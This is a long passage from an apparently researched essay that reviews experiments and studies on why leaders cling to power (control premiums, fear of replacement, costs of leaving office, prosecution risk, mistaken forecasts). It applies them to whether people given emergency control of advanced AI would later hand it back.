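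The result also bears on an older dispute about the causes of corruption in Africa. A grant summary on Grantome, for experiments with local leaders in Zambia and Tanzania, describes two opposing views: that officials become corrupt after they take office because of the institutions they work in, or that corruption is part of the wider culture and was there all along. The Zambian study supports the view that office changes people, at least where reciprocity is concerned.

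However, comparing winners with losers leaves out people who never ran. Losing might have made the losers less willing to repay others, which would make the winners look more reciprocal even if holding office had not changed them.

A holder of emergency power who is more inclined to return favours might want to honour the public's trust by leaving on time. But the engineers, officers and officials who helped the holder take control would have done more specific favours, and they could lose their jobs or be prosecuted after a hand-over. The holder might stay in power for their sake.

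How a leader gained power may also affect whom they feel they owe. Drazen and Ozbay offer reciprocity as one explanation of why elected leaders take more account of other people's interests than appointed leaders do. Elected leaders may want to return the favour to the voters who chose them. Someone who took control of AI without an election would have no such reason to consider the public's interests.

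### Who seeks power

The leader experiments and the Zambian study help to show what power does to people, but not what kind of person seeks it. Evidence on that question differs between countries. Hanna and Wang (2017) found that Indian students who cheated more in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs. Barfort and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in Denmark, where the more honest students were keener on public service. One possible reason is that corruption is much rarer in Denmark, so a dishonest person has less to gain from a government job there. If so, institutions affect who applies for these jobs as well as how officials behave. Most government jobs carry little power, though, so neither study is strong evidence about people who want to lead a country.

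A position with exclusive control of the most capable AI systems and no outside checks would be more like the Indian case, because a dishonest person could expect to profit from it. People who care about their reputation might also avoid it, since the public could blame them for disasters they did not cause.

Voters can also favour selfish leaders. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), participants elected representatives who decided how much to contribute in a shared game. After the first game, the representatives who won re-election had contributed significantly less than those the voters removed. Players who had pledged to be selfish gave 71% of their votes to selfish candidates, and those who had pledged to be fair gave 79% of theirs to fair ones. Honest elections may therefore put selfish people in charge if enough voters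 want someone who will bargain hard for them.

The Swiss data suggest that harmful choices depend on both who leads and how much power they have. Leaders who made many harmful choices in the first stage usually made many in the third (a correlation of 0.79), so the choice of leader made a large difference. But giving randomly chosen leaders more power also increased harmful choices. Choosing leaders by lot would prevent ambitious people from selecting themselves, but whoever was chosen would still face the temptations of office.

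### From one session to years in power

In the second Swiss experiment, leaders earned $59 on average. Each harmful choice added $1 to a leader's default payment, or $3 with the most lucrative option. Larger stakes might make people behave worse because they have more to gain, or better because the harm is greater and harder to ignore. The shares of corrupt leaders in these games therefore don't indicate how many heads of government or AI executives would abuse their power.

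The short duration probably hides some effects of power. A leader whose role ends the same day has no time to make enemies or come to believe that nobody else could do the job. A single session also can't show whether people who are tempted at first learn to resist, as some officials may with experience.

The laboratory leaders were also anonymous and faced no penalty. A prime minister has to deal with courts, journalists and a parliament, and the head of an AI company has a board, employees and competitors. These checks should make both behave better than an anonymous student facing the same temptation. But the Finnish experiment suggests that this restraint depends on other people's ability to act.

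Leaders in these games could also easily recognise a selfish choice, because they could see exactly what each follower would lose. The harm from delay in handing over power is much less clear, and experiments with fixed payments cannot show how people behave when they are unsure which choice does more harm.

Generosity in these games also doesn't show that a leader would leave when asked, because a generous leader might refuse to give up the role and a greedy one might gladly sell it.

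## Why people hold on to control: its value and the threat of losing it

A leader who would gladly sell a position probably values it for what it brings in, while one who turns down a good price may value control for its own sake. Economists test for this motive by offering people more money, on average, if they let someone else decide. The control premium is the amount of expected earnings people will give up to decide for themselves.

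People also have ordinary reasons to keep a decision for themselves. A factory owner who won't let her manager choose the suppliers may think he would choose badly or favour his friends. Her refusal is evidence of a control premium only if these worries don't fully explain it.

### Measuring the value of a decision

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to separate the two. One participant, the principal, has the right to make a decision that affects her own pay and a second participant's, the agent's. She can keep this right or delegate it to him. Whoever decides also chooses how much effort to put in, and more effort makes success more likely.

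The principal first states what she would do if she kept the decision. Her answer determines a gamble with known prizes and odds, called the control lottery. She also states the minimum effort she would require from the agent to let him decide, which determines a second gamble, the delegation lottery. Because she chose that minimum herself, she should be indifferent between deciding and delegating when the agent's effort exactly meets it.

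In the second part, she sees the same two gambles again, but now there is nothing to decide or delegate. For each one, she gives the certain sum that she would accept in its place, known as its certainty equivalent. If she cares only about outcomes, the two sums should be equal. If she also values making the decision, then

value of the control lottery + value of deciding = value of the delegation lottery

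In an invented example, a principal who keeps the decision has a 50% chance of winning 200 points and otherwise gets nothing. She says she would delegate only if the agent worked hard enough to give her at least a 60% chance of 190 points. Later, she values the same two gambles with no decision right attached, and would exchange the first for a certain 90 points and the second for a certain 99. Since she treated them as equally good when the first included the right to decide, that right must have been worth 9 points to her, or 10% of the first gamble's value.

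In the actual experiment, the premium averaged roughly 17% and was positive for most participants. In points, it was larger when the stakes were higher. Neither distrust of the agent nor dislike of risk can easily explain the result. The principal delegated only if the agent reached the effort she had demanded, and dislike of risk affects how she values both gambles.

Researchers disagree about why people pay to keep control. In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel measured three possible motives separately: freedom of choice, power over others and a dislike of interference. They conclude that most people keep the right to decide because they don't want others to interfere. But researchers who repeated Bartling and colleagues' method in France and Japan found no sign that the premium came from wanting to affect another person or to avoid being affected by one.

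People's reasons for wanting control matter for a hand-over of AI. Someone who mainly dislikes interference might give up control in exchange for firm guarantees of their own future freedom. Those guarantees would mean little to someone who enjoys deciding what happens to other people.

### Keeping authority at a loss

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) used a related game to show that people often keep authority when they would earn more by delegating it. A principal and an agent must choose one of many projects that look identical at first. Each can pay for a better chance of learning what the projects are worth. If both succeed, the one with authority can ignore the other's advice and pick the project they prefer. If only one succeeds, the other does best to follow that person's recommendation. If neither succeeds, both receive a low fallback payment.

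An agent with authority works harder, which saves the principal effort, but she more often ends up with his favourite project instead of hers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that her favourite project is worth 100 points to her, his favourite is worth 90 and the fallback is worth 20. Whoever has authority has a 60% chance of learning the projects' values, and the other has a 20% chance. Before she pays for her effort, the principal can expect

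- 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 90 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 20 = 73.6 points if she keeps authority
- 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 20 = 68.4 points if she delegates

If she loses 14.4 points for the higher effort and 1.6 for the lower, she ends up with 59.2 points by keeping authority and 66.8 by delegating. Delegating leaves her better off because his favourite project is nearly as good for her as her own.

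The principals in the experiment delegated only about 40% of the time when doing so would have raised their expected income. Pessimism about the agents was not the reason, because given the effort the principals themselves expected from the agents, delegating would have earned them more in a clear majority of cases.

Fehr and colleagues found that much of the reluctance to delegate came from a dislike of being overruled. A principal who delegated could receive the agent's favourite project because she had learned nothing, or because the agent had ignored what she had learned. The project paid her the same either way, but principals whose agents had overruled them were significantly less likely to delegate in the next round. In a separate version, a principal who delegated never learned the projects' values, so the agent could not overrule her. Principals delegated significantly more in that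 version, even though delegating was less profitable.

Regret could explain this pattern. A principal can see what she lost by delegating only if she knows which project she would have picked. After a hand-over, someone who had run the most capable AI systems for years would understand the systems well enough to notice every decision they would have made differently. They might stay in power to avoid that regret.

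People with authority also put in more effort than the game's theory predicts. Between 30% and 50% of those without it, depending on the version, chose no effort at all, although a little effort was almost always worthwhile. Similarly, a parliament may learn little about AI because it has no say, and a leader who sees this might wrongly conclude that it could never take over. The principals in the experiment mostly avoided this mistake, since they had reasonable expectations about the agents' effort.

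People who overestimate their own ability can seem to value control for its own sake. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and asked them how likely they and their partner were to get it right. By those estimates, which include any overconfidence, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions, but participants did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to control their own payment.

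In an earlier version of *The Control Premium*, participants were 20% more likely to bet on themselves than they would have been if they had cared only about money and judged everyone's ability accurately. The control premium was the only possible explanation for 34% of that excess. Overconfidence may account for much of the rest. Better information could correct a leader's inflated opinion of their own judgment, but it would not remove the premium, because people with a premium keep control even when they know they would do better by giving it up.

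### Power over other people

In most of these experiments, the participants were at least partly protecting their own pay. A person with emergency control of AI decides mainly for others, and people may value that kind of control differently.

In Pikulina and Tergiman's *Preferences for power* (2020), participants could accept a lower payment in exchange for power over someone else's payment. A substantial fraction accepted, although the power brought them no other benefit. They valued the power more when they directly determined the other person's payment, and how much they valued it also depended on how much discretion they had. Emergency control of AI would give its holders a great deal of direct power over others and discretion in using it.

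Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, devised a stricter test and ran it online in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. Each participant first made ten choices between two ways of paying two strangers. One gave each stranger 2,000 points. The other gave one stranger 3,000 points and the second an amount that a computer kept adjusting until the participant seemed to like the two options equally.

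The participant then saw these two options again, with two new strangers, and could choose between them or leave the choice to someone else. Choosing sometimes cost points and sometimes earned a bonus. The participant's pay did not otherwise depend on the decision, nobody was watching, and their earlier choices had shown that they considered the options equally good, so anyone who still accepted a cost to choose was giving up points for the power itself.

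Of the 1,514 people in the analysis, 41.4% were willing to pay to choose, 39.8% placed no value on choosing and 18.8% were willing to pay to avoid it. Those who wanted the power would give up an average of 8.2% of their 2,000 points for it, and those who disliked it would give up 4.7% to avoid it. The first group's average was worth about 14 pence, at 1,200 points to the pound. A sum this small shows that the preference exists, but gives little idea of whether it could outweigh a promise to millions of people.

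The result also depends on whether the computer correctly judged, in the first step, when a participant liked both options equally. If it was wrong, the participant had an ordinary reason to want to choose, which was to get the option they preferred. About two-thirds of participants made perfectly consistent choices in that step, so such errors are unlikely to explain the whole result. Some people may also have paid just to have something to do.

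Gomez-Martinez and Herz found that people who valued power more gave less weight to equality between the strangers. In a questionnaire, they also agreed more strongly that rule by a strong leader or the army is a good way to govern a country, and less strongly that democracy is. These links remained after adjusting for income, education and personality. If such people are also more eager to take control in an emergency, the person who ends up with it may be unusually reluctant to return it to an elected body. But the study did not test who seeks positions of power. Its results also suggest that a sizeable minority would be relieved to give up control.

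The value of power may have several parts. Gidseg (2026), in *Allures of Power Data*, distinguishes a person's awareness of their own power, other people's awareness of it, and being able to choose what others get. Public honours for leaving on time could replace some of the recognition, but not the ability to choose what others get.

### Founders who stay in charge

Company founders face a similar choice with far more money at stake. Lew Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997, raised two large rounds of investment and gave the investors three of the five board seats. The board then replaced him as chief executive with a more experienced manager, who led the company to a $375 million sale in 2006. Cirne admitted that he could not have created so much value himself, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his replacement. At his next company he relied on his own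 money for as long as he could and kept control of the board, even when that meant slower growth.

In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) tells Cirne's story and tests whether it is typical, using surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science startups from 2005 to 2012. A company scored one point if a founder was still chief executive, and another if founders and other insiders held most board seats. Each point was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower, so a company with both points would be worth roughly 31% to 39% less than a similar company with neither. The difference was larger among companies at least three years old.

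These figures do not strictly measure a control premium. Founders of weak companies may keep control because no investor wants to buy in, in which case the low value causes the control. Wasserman reduced this problem by comparing each company with itself in different years, but he did not assume that the cause ran in only one direction. A company's value also differs from its founder's wealth. A 60% stake in a $10 million company is worth more than a 20% stake in a $20 million one.

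According to Axios' *The founder control premium* (2021), investors no longer seemed to mark down founder-dominated companies, and Tesla was a prime example of one that traded at a premium. But Tesla is one of the most successful companies of its generation, while Wasserman's sample included startups that had not yet raised any money, so a few famous successes do not contradict his average.

Wasserman's explanation of why founders become less suited to running their companies may also apply to people who take control in an emergency. Founders often have the technical skill to create a product but not the skills to run the larger company that follows. Similarly, someone who is good at seizing laboratories and stopping a dangerous project may be poor at supervising AI in peacetime. They may also be attached to their original strategy and their first colleagues. Wasserman lists these attachments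 among the reasons a new chief executive can make changes that a founder won't.

### When leaders fear replacement

The principals and most of the founders could keep control if they were willing to pay for it. Other leaders could lose their position no matter how much they would pay, and that threat can change how they treat the people under them.

Jon Maner and Nicole Mead studied such leaders in five experiments with students, published as *The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power* (2010). They made participants leaders of small groups and gave them authority over the other members. In some conditions the leader's position was secure, and in others it could pass to someone else in the group. Maner and Mead also measured dominance motivation, the desire for authority over other people, with a questionnaire.

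Most leaders acted in the group's interest, but those who both wanted dominance and could lose their position did not. These leaders withheld information that would have helped the group, excluded a highly skilled member, and kept a capable member from influencing a task. Leaders with little desire for dominance did none of this, even when their position was insecure. The self-serving behaviour also disappeared when the group competed with another group.

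Charleen Case and Maner followed this up in *Divide and Conquer* (2014), which examined relationships between subordinates. Leaders who wanted dominance and felt insecure limited communication among subordinates and kept a talented subordinate from forming bonds with the others. Although such bonds could help the group work well, they could also let its members unite behind a new leader.

A person in charge of AI could do the same things with a respectable excuse. Laboratories that guard dangerous systems have good reason to restrict information and keep teams apart, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether a rule protects the systems or the leader. One clue would be whether the restrictions fall most heavily on the people best able to replace the leader.

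The effect of a rival group is only partly reassuring. While a foreign competitor threatens to build an uncontrollable system, even a leader who loves dominance may share information and promote able colleagues. But this incentive fades with the threat, just when the leader should hand over power. The leader also gains a motive to keep the rivalry alive, or at least to keep talking about it.

In *Serving the Self from the Seat of Power* (2014), Melissa Williams reviews research on self-serving leaders and describes several threats that may lead leaders to focus on keeping power at other people's expense. These include an insecure position and doubts about their own ability. By this account, a leader who feels unable to do the job may hold on to a position they would have given up if they felt competent.

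Insecurity may also affect how many risks leaders take. In the four studies in *Something to Lose and Nothing to Gain* (2011), Jennifer Jordan, Niro Sivanathan and Adam Galinsky compared people with secure and insecure power. Their tasks included blackjack and a game in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. People with insecure power took more risks than people with secure power. But among people without power, those with no prospect of gaining any took more risks than those whose position might change.

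Jordan and colleagues attribute both results to stress. People with insecure power showed more physical signs of stress, and directly raising people's stress made them take more risks. This complicates the general finding that power makes people bolder, because an average across all powerful people combines those whose power is secure with those who fear losing it.

All of these findings need larger replications. Each is a claim that one factor changes the effect of another, for example that insecurity affects only people who want dominance. Testing such a claim means comparing two differences across four groups. If the groups are equal in size, the margin of error is twice that of a simple comparison between halves of the sample, so researchers need about four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size. The leaders in these studies were also temporary and had little to lose,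 as in the Swiss pay experiments.

### A fixed date for the hand-over

Fehr and colleagues think their results strengthen the case for term limits, because politicians who value power for itself may try to stay in office longer than is good for the public. A fixed date for returning control of AI would work similarly. But the leader would know from the first day that the position will end, and the leadership experiments suggest that some leaders react badly to the prospect of losing power.

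But the insecure leaders in those experiments were only at risk of losing their position, and the outcome could depend on who else in the group looked capable, so sidelining a talented member was a way to stay. Sidelining a successor does not help a leader stay if they will certainly have to leave on a known date.

Let V be the value that the leader places on staying, p the chance that the hand-over happens if the leader cooperates, q the chance that it happens if the leader obstructs it, and c the cost of obstruction, including any punishment. A leader who simply weighs these up will obstruct when

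(p − q) × V > c

Suppose V is 100 and c is 10. If obstruction would lower the chance of a hand-over only from 98% to 95%, the leader's expected gain is 3, which is less than c, so they have no reason to try. If the date is easier to change and obstruction would lower the chance from 90% to 60%, the expected gain is 30, which is well above c, so they have a strong reason. A higher control premium raises V, so the date has to be harder to change when the leader loves power. A leader with an illusion of control would overestimate p − q, and might obstruct a hand-over they had no chance of stopping.

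A firm departure date does not prevent all defensive behavior. Leaders who can't stay may still put loyal people in key posts, keep a copy of the AI systems or weaken their successors because they fear what those successors will do to them. The stress of soon losing power could also make leaders reckless in their final months, when a dramatic success might seem the only remaining argument for an extension.

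None of these experiments compared leaders who may lose power with leaders who certainly will. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning leaders to three groups: one with secure positions, one whose members could be replaced at any time, and one whose members must all step down after the tenth round. If the third group shared information as freely as the first, uncertainty about losing power would be the main cause of defensive behavior. If it shared as little as the second, or even less as the tenth round approached, the main cause would be the expected loss itself.

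Until someone runs such a test, the most worrying case is a leader who has a fixed date for leaving office but the authority to postpone it. That leader would face the threat of losing power and still have reason to hope that defensive conduct will work.

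## What losing power costs former leaders

How hard a leader resists a fixed leaving date depends partly on what they expect to lose. Former leaders lose their job, their staff, other people's attention and part of their identity. They often lose a salary too, and some lose their protection from courts and enemies. Most of the detailed evidence comes from ordinary politicians in peaceful democracies, who had far less power than someone with sole control of the most capable AI systems would have.

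### Work and income

*Life After Losing or Leaving* (Theakston, Gouge and Honeyman, 2007) reports a survey of former British members of parliament. The questionnaire went to 343 members of the Association of Former Members of Parliament, which had commissioned the research, and 184 replied. Of these, 72 had lost an election and 112 had retired. People who join such an association may miss Parliament more than those who don't, but 46 of the respondents sat in the House of Lords, so they had not left politics altogether.

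An MP who loses an election is out of work the next morning. According to The Week's *Parliament to P45*, defeated MPs lose a salary that starts at £91,000, receive some compensation and have four months to close their offices. New work can be hard to find. Spill's *Former MPs struggle to get jobs* cites a survey of MPs who left in 2010, in which 42% of respondents were still out of work after three months and 11% after a year. One former MP sent more than 224 applications and got three interviews. Byrne and Theakston also surveyed MPs who left that year and concluded in *Leaving the House* that the popular belief that former MPs move easily into lucrative private jobs is largely mistaken.

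Comparing winners with candidates who narrowly lost shows more clearly how much money office is worth. *Returns to Office in National and Local Politics* (Kotakorpi, Poutvaara and Tervi) found that winning a seat in the Finnish parliament initially raised annual earnings by about €20,000. Most of the gain came while the winners held office, so they lost it when they left. In Denmark, *Reward or punishment* (Dahlgaard, Kjøller and Kristensen) found that nearly all new MPs gained income in their first term, but the quarter of candidates who had earned the most before politics gained nothing in the long run.

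Former heads of government in rich democracies can do much better financially. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) reports that Bill and Hillary Clinton earned $140 million from speeches between 2007 and 2015. Money is therefore a weak reason for such a leader to stay in power, and probably a weaker one for a technology executive who is already rich.

### Staff, attention and identity

People in office rely on staff to get things done, and the staff usually lose their jobs when the officeholder does. Some of the defeated MPs surveyed by Theakston and colleagues spent their first weeks comforting employees and helping them find work. Sue Doughty, who lost her seat in 2005, also had to clear a huge number of constituents' files from her office before she could think about her own future.

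Attention can disappear just as quickly. A former minister told Theakston and colleagues that his old contacts never returned his calls: "I became a non-person." Another former MP would listen to the morning news and form opinions, then realise that nobody wanted to hear them. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, jokingly called this common complaint "relevance deprivation syndrome". Asked what they missed, 53% of the former MPs chose being at the centre of things, 51% being able to influence events and 46% the company of other MPs, while 17% named nothing they particularly missed.

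Former leaders can find new companions, and some can stay in the public eye, but influence over events is harder to replace, especially for those who used to make the final decision.

Leaving office also changed how some people saw themselves. In the same survey, 76 former MPs (41%) described an effect on their sense of status or worth, while 84 (46%) reported no decline. A few felt better. Oona King, a Labour MP who lost her seat in 2005, said defeat had given her back her life, including time with her husband and friends.

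Jane Roberts, who has written a book on losing political office, studied former council leaders and MPs from across the political spectrum, along with their partners where possible. Ten of the politicians had stood down and ten had lost, according to her article for New Local. She could therefore compare the two kinds of exit, but the group was too small and selective to show how common each reaction is. Most of the former politicians grieved for their office, including those who had chosen to leave. In LSE's *Leaving political office in Britain*, she quotes one who compared it to a bereavement without a funeral. In *The process of leaving political office in Britain* (2018), Roberts suggests that needlessly harsh exits may deter some politicians from standing down.

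Neither study compared politicians with people who had lost other demanding jobs. A surgeon or a head teacher may also grieve after retiring, so the interviews do not show that losing power hurts more than losing another job that gave life a purpose.

Company leaders describe similar losses. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management scholar, based *The Hero's Farewell* (1988) largely on interviews with about fifty prominent retired chief executives. He sorted them into four types. "Monarchs" stay until they die or someone overthrows them, and "generals" leave reluctantly and plot a return. "Ambassadors" leave willingly and remain as advisers, while "governors" go on to other work. The psychoanalyst Manfred Kets de Vries, drawing on his work with executives, described leaders who cannot let go because they fear a successor will destroy what they built. Both accounts rely on selected cases, so they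 are better evidence of why some executives struggle to leave than of how many do.

A "general" would be especially dangerous after emergency control of AI. A retired chief executive who wants to return has to win over a board, but someone who kept a copy of the AI systems might not need anyone's permission.

### Does losing office shorten lives?

If losing power seriously damaged people's health, it might also shorten their lives. Studies of politicians' lifespans seem at first to contradict each other about whether it does.

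In 2015 Andrew Olenski, Matthew Abola and Anupam Jena compared elected heads of government in 17 countries with runners-up who never held the office. The sample was 279 winners and 261 runners-up, according to TYWKIWDBI's *Do heads of government age more quickly?* (2016), a blog post that quotes their paper. The winners lived 4.4 fewer years after their last election (95% interval 2.1 to 6.6), but the two groups may have differed in age at that election. After the researchers adjusted for life expectancy, the gap was 2.7 years and the leaders' risk of death was 23% higher, according to Harvard Medical School's *Election Risk*. Jena suggested that the stress of governing was the cause.

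*Run For Your Life?* (Borgschulte and Vogler, 2017) uses data on nearly 21,000 American candidates for governor, the Senate and the House of Representatives. Candidates who narrowly won lived 2.2 years longer than those who narrowly lost, or 1.2 years longer after adjusting for age and other characteristics. The published version (Borgschulte and Vogler, 2019) also reports a gain of more than a year, with the strongest effect among governors.

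*Longevity returns to political office* (Barfort, Klemmensen and Larsen, 2020) reports a much larger effect. The study covers 1,092 candidacies for governor between 1945 and 2012, all by people who had since died. Narrow winners lived about 5.7 to 8.7 years longer than narrow losers, depending on the adjustments.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *No, I don’t believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that . . .*, finds this effect implausibly large. When he counted each candidate only once, adjusted for age and looked at races decided by less than ten percentage points, the estimated gain fell to 2.4 years, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) also of 2.4 years. The estimate rose to 7.5 years when he included only races decided by less than five points. He also argues that the study had too few candidates to detect a realistic effect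 of a year or two, so its large estimate is suspect for the same reason as those of the small priming experiments.

In *A response to Andrew Gelman*, Larsen accuses Gelman of choosing an analysis that made the effect on lifespan disappear. Adding age to the original method still gives a gain of 5.3 years. Larsen also points out that Borgschulte and Vogler found a gain of 6.3 years in their most similar sample. But both teams studied American governors over many of the same decades, so their results don't independently confirm each other. Gelman also had a good reason to count each person once, since including every race a candidate ran counts the same death several times.

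The finding about heads of government may be compatible with a modest gain in lifespan for narrow winners. Borgschulte and Vogler found that candidates who won by larger margins tended to die sooner. Among candidates for governor, each extra ten percentage points was associated with 0.64 fewer years of life. The figure for presidential candidates was similar, though not statistically significant. Olenski and colleagues compared all winners with all runners-up, including those who won easily, so the gap they found may partly reflect traits of people who win by large margins. Leading a country may also harm health more than governing a state, but Borgschulte and Vogler found no sign that governors in more stressful circumstances died sooner.

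Most of these comparisons are between people who won an office and people who did not, so the closest evidence on losing power comes from members of the House of Representatives who ran for re-election. Those who narrowly kept their seats lived 1.9 years longer than those who narrowly lost them, but the difference fell to about nine months and was no longer significant after adjustments. Barfort and colleagues report that both winners and losers in their sample outlived the average American of the same age. Losing office may shorten some people's lives slightly, but there is no good evidence of a large effect.

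### Exile, prison and death

Unlike defeated British MPs, who rarely have to worry about prison, leaders elsewhere often do. When they lose office, they can also lose the protection of guards, loyal courts and an army. Democratic Audit reports that 6.5% of rulers who have left power in non-Western countries since 1989 ended up in jail, and 2% were killed. The risks are greater in sub-Saharan Africa, where 23% of the rulers who lost power after the Cold War went into exile, about 8% went to jail and 5% were killed.

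These averages combine leaders who retired on schedule with leaders whom soldiers removed by force. Goemans (2008) shows in *Which Way Out?* that a leader's later fate depends heavily on how they lose office. In data he helped collect on leaders of 188 countries between 1875 and 2004, those who lost power irregularly, for example in a coup, were punished much more often than those who left by the normal rules.

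Leaders who leave office on schedule may be safe partly because they had less to answer for. Leaders with many enemies or crimes to hide may refuse to leave that way because they expect punishment, and leaving normally would not necessarily make them safe.

Even so, staying too long is risky. In an invented example, a leader who steps down now has a 10% chance of going to prison, while one who stays has a 30% chance of being overthrown and, if overthrown, an 80% chance of being punished. The total risk from staying is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, so leaving is safer. If loyal AI systems reduced the chance of an overthrow to 5%, the risk of staying would fall to 4%, and a leader who cared only about personal safety would stay. Emergency control of AI could therefore remove one of the ordinary reasons to leave early.

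Fear of what happens after leaving office may also affect leaders' other decisions. Debs and Goemans argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders are more willing to make concessions for peace when losing office would harm them less.

### Leaders who fear a trial

Exile used to give unpopular leaders a comfortable way out. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, gives the examples of Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, who retired to Hawaii, and Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti, who moved to the French Riviera. Their opponents at home got rid of them, and the leaders escaped punishment.

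International prosecution has made exile a less reliable way for leaders to leave power safely. Charles Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 and went to Nigeria, but he lost that refuge in 2006 and an international court later convicted him of war crimes. Leaders with cleaner records can still retire abroad, but Krcmaric argues that the threat of such trials discourages exile among those responsible for atrocities, because they may be prosecuted wherever they go.

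In an earlier paper, Krcmaric contrasts Idi Amin of Uganda with Muammar Gaddafi of Libya. Amin fled as his enemies approached the capital in 1979 and later lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia. Gaddafi fought to the death in 2011, although several states had offered him sanctuary. The contrast fits Krcmaric's argument but cannot prove it. The two men may have judged their chances of winning differently, for example, and Gaddafi had ruled for 42 years, compared with Amin's eight.

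Fear of prosecution probably gives leaders a reason not to commit crimes, but once they have committed one, it gives them a reason to stay in power. Someone who broke laws in the first weeks of emergency control of AI, for example by imprisoning engineers or attacking a foreign data centre, could have reason to stay even while they still intended to leave. Immunity could reduce their fear of a trial if they believed that later governments would respect it.

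### Expected and actual distress

A prison sentence can be as bad as a leader fears, but the emotional pain of losing power may be easier to misjudge. People often overestimate how strongly and for how long a loss will hurt, a tendency psychologists call the impact bias.

In 1998, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported that university lecturers expected to be much less happy for years if they failed to get tenure, a permanent post. But those who had failed to get it some years earlier were about as happy as those who had succeeded. The researchers argued that people make such errors partly because they fail to anticipate how well they will adapt, for instance by finding new interests or deciding that the job was not so good after all. Other psychologists have since argued that the wording of the questions exaggerates the bias.

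If leaders also overestimate how long the loss of power will hurt, fear of leaving could keep them in place even when the real loss would be moderate. Suppose leaving lowers a leader's well-being by 10 points and the loss fades steadily to nothing. The total loss is then half the initial drop multiplied by the number of years it takes to fade. A leader who expects to recover in eight years predicts a total of 40, but if recovery takes two years, the actual total is only 10. If keeping a promise to leave is worth 25 to the leader, the leader will stay because of the mistaken forecast, even though leaving would have been the better choice for them.

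Nobody appears to have tested this by recording political leaders' or chief executives' predictions before they left and their feelings afterwards. The survey by Theakston and colleagues covers only the feelings afterwards. About 78 respondents answered its questions about losing a seat, including a few who had been defeated earlier in their careers or had lost their seats in other ways. Forty per cent had felt upset and 29% shocked. The feelings lasted a year or less for 38% and one or two years for another 10%, but 24% described effects that were still continuing or had lasted much longer.

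Some former politicians seem to have underestimated the loss. James Sunderland, a Conservative who lost his seat at the 2024 election, told PoliticsHome that the experience was "much more profound than I thought it would be". Many of the people Roberts interviewed also found the emotional effects more complicated than they had expected, and she writes that politicians in office dislike thinking about their departure. People may misremember what they expected, but these accounts are still a reason to doubt that the usual bias applies to leaders.

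A leader could also underestimate the loss at first and overestimate it later. Someone who promises during an emergency to leave in five years may barely consider how leaving will feel, and so promise too lightly. As the date approaches, they may think of little else and expect the emptiness to last for the rest of their life. This is speculation, but researchers could test it with officials who have term limits. They could ask the officials how they expect to feel after leaving, both when they take office and a year before they leave, and then follow them for several years afterwards.

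## What happened to earlier promises to return power

A promise to return power is partly a prediction of what the person making it will want and do years later. Psychologists have compared people's predictions about their own behavior with what they later did, mostly in small matters such as charity and exercise. The closest evidence on power itself comes from soldiers who overthrew a government and called their own rule temporary, and from presidents who reached their constitutional term limits.

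### Predicting one's own conduct

People typically think they are more generous than their peers, which can't be true of most of them. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, tested whether people misjudge themselves or others. In one study, they asked Cornell students about an upcoming charity daffodil sale. 83% expected to buy at least one flower, and on average they guessed that 56% of other students would. When the sale came, 43% bought one, so the students had overestimated others by 13 percentage points and themselves by 40.

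An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, concludes that people predict their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own. If so, someone about to take emergency power might learn more about how they will behave from what others did in the same position than from examining their own motives. But the students in the daffodil study were predicting a purchase that cost very little, and none had promised to make it. A public promise may influence behaviour more than a prediction does, though power is also much more tempting than saving a small amount of money.

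A firm intention helps people do what they said they would, but less than one might expect. McDermott (2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour, so intentions account for about 28% of the variation in what people do. This may overstate their influence, because people who already exercise, for example, also tend to intend to exercise.

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) avoided this problem by combining 47 experiments in which a randomly chosen group received a treatment that significantly strengthened its intentions. Intentions rose by an average of d = 0.66, but behaviour changed by only d = 0.36, which means the average person in the treated group does more of the intended behaviour than about 64% of the untreated group. McDermott contrasts this result with a 2012 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau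 that found a weaker link for physical activity.

These figures suggest that a much firmer intention to leave would make a leader only somewhat more likely to go. They may not apply to leaders, however, because people often skip exercise when they forget or feel tired, and those are unlikely reasons for a leader to stay in power.

A leader's wishes can also change in ways they did not foresee. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) argues that people exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones, a mistake it calls projection bias. Some of its evidence comes from an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack for a time the following week when they would probably not be hungry. Of those who were hungry when they chose, 42% picked something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those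 who had recently eaten.

Loewenstein and colleagues express the bias as a weighted average:

predicted value = (1 − α) × true future value + α × present value

A person with an α of 0 predicts their future wishes perfectly, and a person with an α of 1 assumes their wishes won't change. Suppose being in power is worth 20 to a leader on the day she promises to leave and will be worth 100 five years later, while keeping her word is worth 70 throughout. With an α of 0.5, she predicts that power will be worth 60 to her and sincerely expects to leave. When the time comes, power is worth 100 to her, and she stays. Any α above 0.375 would lead her to make the same mistake.

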